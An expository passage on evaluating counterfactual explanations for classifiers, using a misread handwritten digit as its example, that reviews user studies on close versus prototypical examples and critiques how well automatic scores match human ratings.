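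The preference for small changes comes partly from philosophy. David Lewis argued that a counterfactual statement is about the possible world most like ours in which its condition holds. "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train" is about a world where she left earlier and the timetable stayed the same. Min-Edit and similar algorithms apply this idea to a classifier's inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether people judge plausibility by similarity. Delaney and colleagues write that psychologists have rarely equated the two, and more often link plausibility to how well something fits what a person already knows. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, cite experiments in which imagined events seemed more plausible the more they resembled what had actually happened. The two views lead to the same judgment for many images.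 Lengthening one stroke of a 5, for example, is a small change that also makes sense to people. The judgments differ when the smallest change is invisible, or when a typical example would require redrawing the whole digit.

### Why a typical example can hide the error

Redrawing the misread 5 shows what a 5 looks like, but not which stroke misled the network. Suppose a participant lengthens the top bar, rounds the bowl and straightens the upright, and the network then labels the digit a 5. Any one of these changes might have been enough. A viewer will probably assume it was the one that matters most to people, but the network may have responded to another. A better 5 contains more changes, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered.

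A close counterfactual is more precise. If extending the bar by two pixels changes the label while everything else stays the same, the network is sensitive to the length of the bar in this image. Even an invisible change can be useful to a developer who wants to know how easily the label flips, although it is of little use to an ordinary user.

A researcher could get some of both advantages by starting with the redrawn digit and undoing the changes in every combination. If the redrawing lengthens the bar and changes the bowl and the upright, there are eight versions, including the original and the full redrawing. Suppose the network labels the digit a 5 whenever the bar is longer, and also when the bowl and the upright both change, but not when only one of those two does. Then two corrections contain no unnecessary changes, the longer bar alone and the bowl and upright together. Both are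 large enough to see, and they show which changes are enough for the network to label the digit a 5.

These partial corrections would probably be further from both the prototype and the human's answer than the full redrawing is, so both scores would rank them lower, even though they are more informative about the error.

### Correcting a digit and explaining an error

The human edits may be a poor standard because Delaney and colleagues asked people to help the program label the images correctly, which is a request for a correction as much as for an explanation. A correction can fix the label without showing what caused the mistake, just as someone whose name is misheard on the phone can repeat it clearly without either person learning which sound caused the confusion.

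Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes to minimally changed images near the decision boundary. But their participants never chose between the two kinds, and nobody had to use the edits to understand the network. To show a preference, a study would have to ask people to choose between explanations, and to show that one kind is more useful, it would have to find that people do a task better with it.

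For example, one group could study human edits of several misread digits, another an algorithm's counterfactuals for the same digits, and a third only the digits and the network's labels. All three would then predict how the network labels new, ambiguous digits. If the human edits are better explanations of the network, the first group should predict best.

Human expectations are an especially doubtful guide for judging explanations when a model doesn't behave as people expect. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked 123 people to predict which words a model would select from a short passage to answer a question. One model answered questions normally, while the other followed an odd rule and selected the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage.

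Without explanations, people predicted the odd model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question instead 48% of the time, although they saw the model's real answer after every attempt. Two methods that highlight the words with the most influence on the model raised accuracy to 58% and 69%. For the normal model, the first method did better than the second, at 84% and 79%, so the better method depended on whether the model behaved as people expected.

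González and colleagues tested highlighted words rather than examples, so their figures do not apply directly to counterfactuals. But the model also departed from human expectations when it misread the 5, and an explanation that matches what people think a 5 should look like may work least well in such a case.

### Do people learn more from close or realistic examples?

Kuhl and colleagues compared close counterfactuals with realistic ones in a game. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank in response. Unknown to the players, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

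After every second round, players saw their last two choices, along with counterfactuals that would have given better results. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received counterfactuals from the model's training examples, which Kuhl and colleagues call computationally plausible. They expected the second group to learn more because it would see what the data were really like.

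The opposite happened, but only in the last two of the 12 rounds, when the group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs. The analysis included 74 players, and the difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.112).

The evidence for round 11 is weaker than Kuhl and colleagues suggest. They report a larger test statistic for round 11 than for round 12, but a smaller effect and a larger p-value, so they probably swapped the two statistics. If so, the p-value of 0.012 for round 11 does not include the correction for multiple comparisons that they describe. Only the difference in the final round would clearly remain significant after that correction.

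The game also magnifies small advantages, because each round multiplies the previous pack. A player whose choices multiply the pack by 1.5 each round instead of 1.2 is 25% ahead after one round and has about three times as many aliens after five. A wide gap at the end can therefore come from a small difference in understanding.

When asked which plants mattered, the group with realistic counterfactuals did slightly better, with 3.2 correct judgements out of five against 2.9. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 2.5. The closest counterfactuals may have helped people choose better without helping them state the rule.

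This result is hard to apply to the misread 5. The realistic counterfactuals in the game were ordinary training examples, not prototypes. The smallest change was one leaf, which anyone can see, whereas the smallest change to an image may be invisible. Players also knew nothing about what aliens eat, while everyone in the digit study knew what a 5 looks like. The game is good evidence that realistic examples do not always teach people more, but weak evidence against prototypes for familiar images.

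Closeness does not guarantee learning either. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from a system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined being patients. With each piece of advice, one group saw two past situations that were as similar as possible to the current one. The same advice had been right in one of them, and different advice had been right in the other. A second group saw rules for when the advice would change, such as when the temperature was above a certain level. A third group saw no explanation.

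In the first experiment, 45 people practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The examples did not significantly improve performance on either task. The rules helped people name the deciding factor, but not predict the advice. This makes sense because a rule states the threshold, while people given a pair of examples have to work out where between the two it lies.

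In the second experiment, another 45 people used a system whose advice was correct only two-thirds of the time. Those who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. With about 15 people per group, van der Waa and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement in decisions, though the effect on how often people followed the advice was strong enough to detect.

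### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Many studies ask people how well they understand a system instead of testing their understanding. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed examples to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a program that tries to recognise drawings. When it failed, people who saw examples of what they had meant to draw felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Examples that compared the drawing with other classes did not always improve people's opinions of the system.

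This supports typical examples only if people who feel they understand a system tend to understand it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that the comparisons sometimes exposed the program's limitations. If so, the less popular explanation may have been more informative. In the first insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice. The correlation between how well they thought they understood it and how well they named the deciding factor was 0.19, which was not significant.

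*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's preferences can even reverse when the task changes. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. It explained its judgement with either four meals it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's advice and its explanations.

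| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when deciding for themselves | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to explanations when they have a decision to make. Predicting the AI's decision forces them to look closely. Thinking aloud may do the same, since 8 of 11 people who described their thoughts during the decision task preferred the similar meals. Redrawing a digit also demands close attention, so people's edits may not reflect what would help them when they are busy with something else.

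The similar meals may have helped because some of them were visibly wrong. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce, and it showed meals of fries that clearly did not match the photograph. If the AI had found fries that looked just like churros, its explanation would have been closer to the photograph, but the error would have been harder to notice.

There is some evidence of this with handwritten digits. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people across two experiments how correct a network's labels were. One group also saw the three training images that the network treated as most similar to the digit. For a 6 that the network labelled 0, these were 0s that looked like 6s. The other group saw three unrelated digits instead.

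On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the wrong labels as more correct when they saw the similar images (1.82 versus 1.62 in one experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the other). These ratings are all near the bottom of the scale, so few people were persuaded that the labels were right. People may just have seen why the mistake was understandable, which is a reasonable thing to learn from an explanation. But the result also shows that a well-matched example can make a wrong label seem more acceptable. The examples had no significant effect on trust in the system as a whole, which depended on how many errors people had seen.

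### Do automatic scores predict people's ratings?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with ratings from 167 people. About 24 people rated each of 85 counterfactuals for tabular data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They rated accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single measure of quality.

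The trust score is the closest of the seven to a measure of typicality. It divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from its own class:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{own}}}$$

Each distance is an average over the three nearest training examples of that class. A counterfactual 3 units from the other class and 2 from its own would score 1.5. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score correlated at 0.31 with the average rating, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six scores, including the size of the change and the distance from the training data, all had correlations weaker than 0.1.

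Even the direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers were better ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if higher numbers were better, but they do not mention reversing the scale, and their table of average ratings seems to use the original direction. If the correlations do too, people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals that were closer to their own class.

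The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with some ratings. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive and involved other scores. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

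Combining the scores did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven scores. On average, each kind of model did worse than guessing the mean rating. The best combination they show explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction for heart disease, but they tested 127 combinations on only 25 counterfactuals, so much of that result may be luck.

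People's ratings of specific qualities predict satisfaction much better. Domnich and colleagues analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted it to bring about the desired result. Without these two ratings, the others still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Some of this agreement probably reflects a general impression of each counterfactual, because the same people rated both its qualities and their satisfaction with it. Predicting satisfaction this way also still requires asking people. Neither study tested whether the explanations people liked helped them do anything.

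### What happens when a method optimises the score

A score that agrees with people's judgements may stop agreeing with them once an algorithm searches for images that maximise it. For example, a prototype's Grad-Cos with itself is 1, so a program that returned the prototype 5 for every misread 5 would outscore any real explanation. Likewise, a program trained to imitate human edits could learn to draw neat 5s without using the network whose errors it was supposed to explain.

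Algorithms avoid the first problem by also penalising distance from the query, as the search by Van Looveren and Klaise does. But the result then depends on how the researcher weights the two aims. Suppose the query is at 0 on a line, the prototype is at 1 and the decision boundary is at 0.4. A search that minimises

$$x^2 + w(1-x)^2$$

stops at $x = w/(1+w)$. With a weight $w$ of 1 it stops at 0.5, just past the boundary, and with a weight of 9 it stops at 0.9, close to the prototype. The same algorithm can therefore produce close counterfactuals or typical ones. If one algorithm scores higher than another on similarity to prototypes, the reason may be nothing more than a larger weight.

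A search can also exploit parts of the score unrelated to how typical an image looks, such as the residual factor in a linear classifier. Suppose a counterfactual has probabilities of (0.94, 0.05, 0.01), and the prototype's remaining probability is split equally between the two wrong classes. If an invisible change to the pixels makes the counterfactual's split equal too, the residual factor rises from 0.93 to 1.00. With an image similarity of 0.80, Grad-Cos then rises from 0.75 to 0.80. These numbers are invented, but the search for small changes that moved ProtoPNet's matches to the wrong part of a bird shows that real networks have such weaknesses.

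Optimising explanations for a score can also make the score less informative about them. Liedeker and colleagues generated all their counterfactuals with the method of Van Looveren and Klaise, which already steers them towards prototypes. If most of the counterfactuals were about equally typical, typicality could not explain much of the variation in ratings. The correlation might be stronger in a set that included some very untypical counterfactuals.

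One safeguard is to score the results with a model that the search did not use. The oracle score, another of the seven that Liedeker and colleagues tested, multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers give to the intended class. If the first gives 0.90 and the second only 0.20, the score is 0.18, which suggests that the change exploits a quirk of the first classifier. But a developer may need to know about that quirk. The oracle score also had almost no overall correlation with people's ratings.
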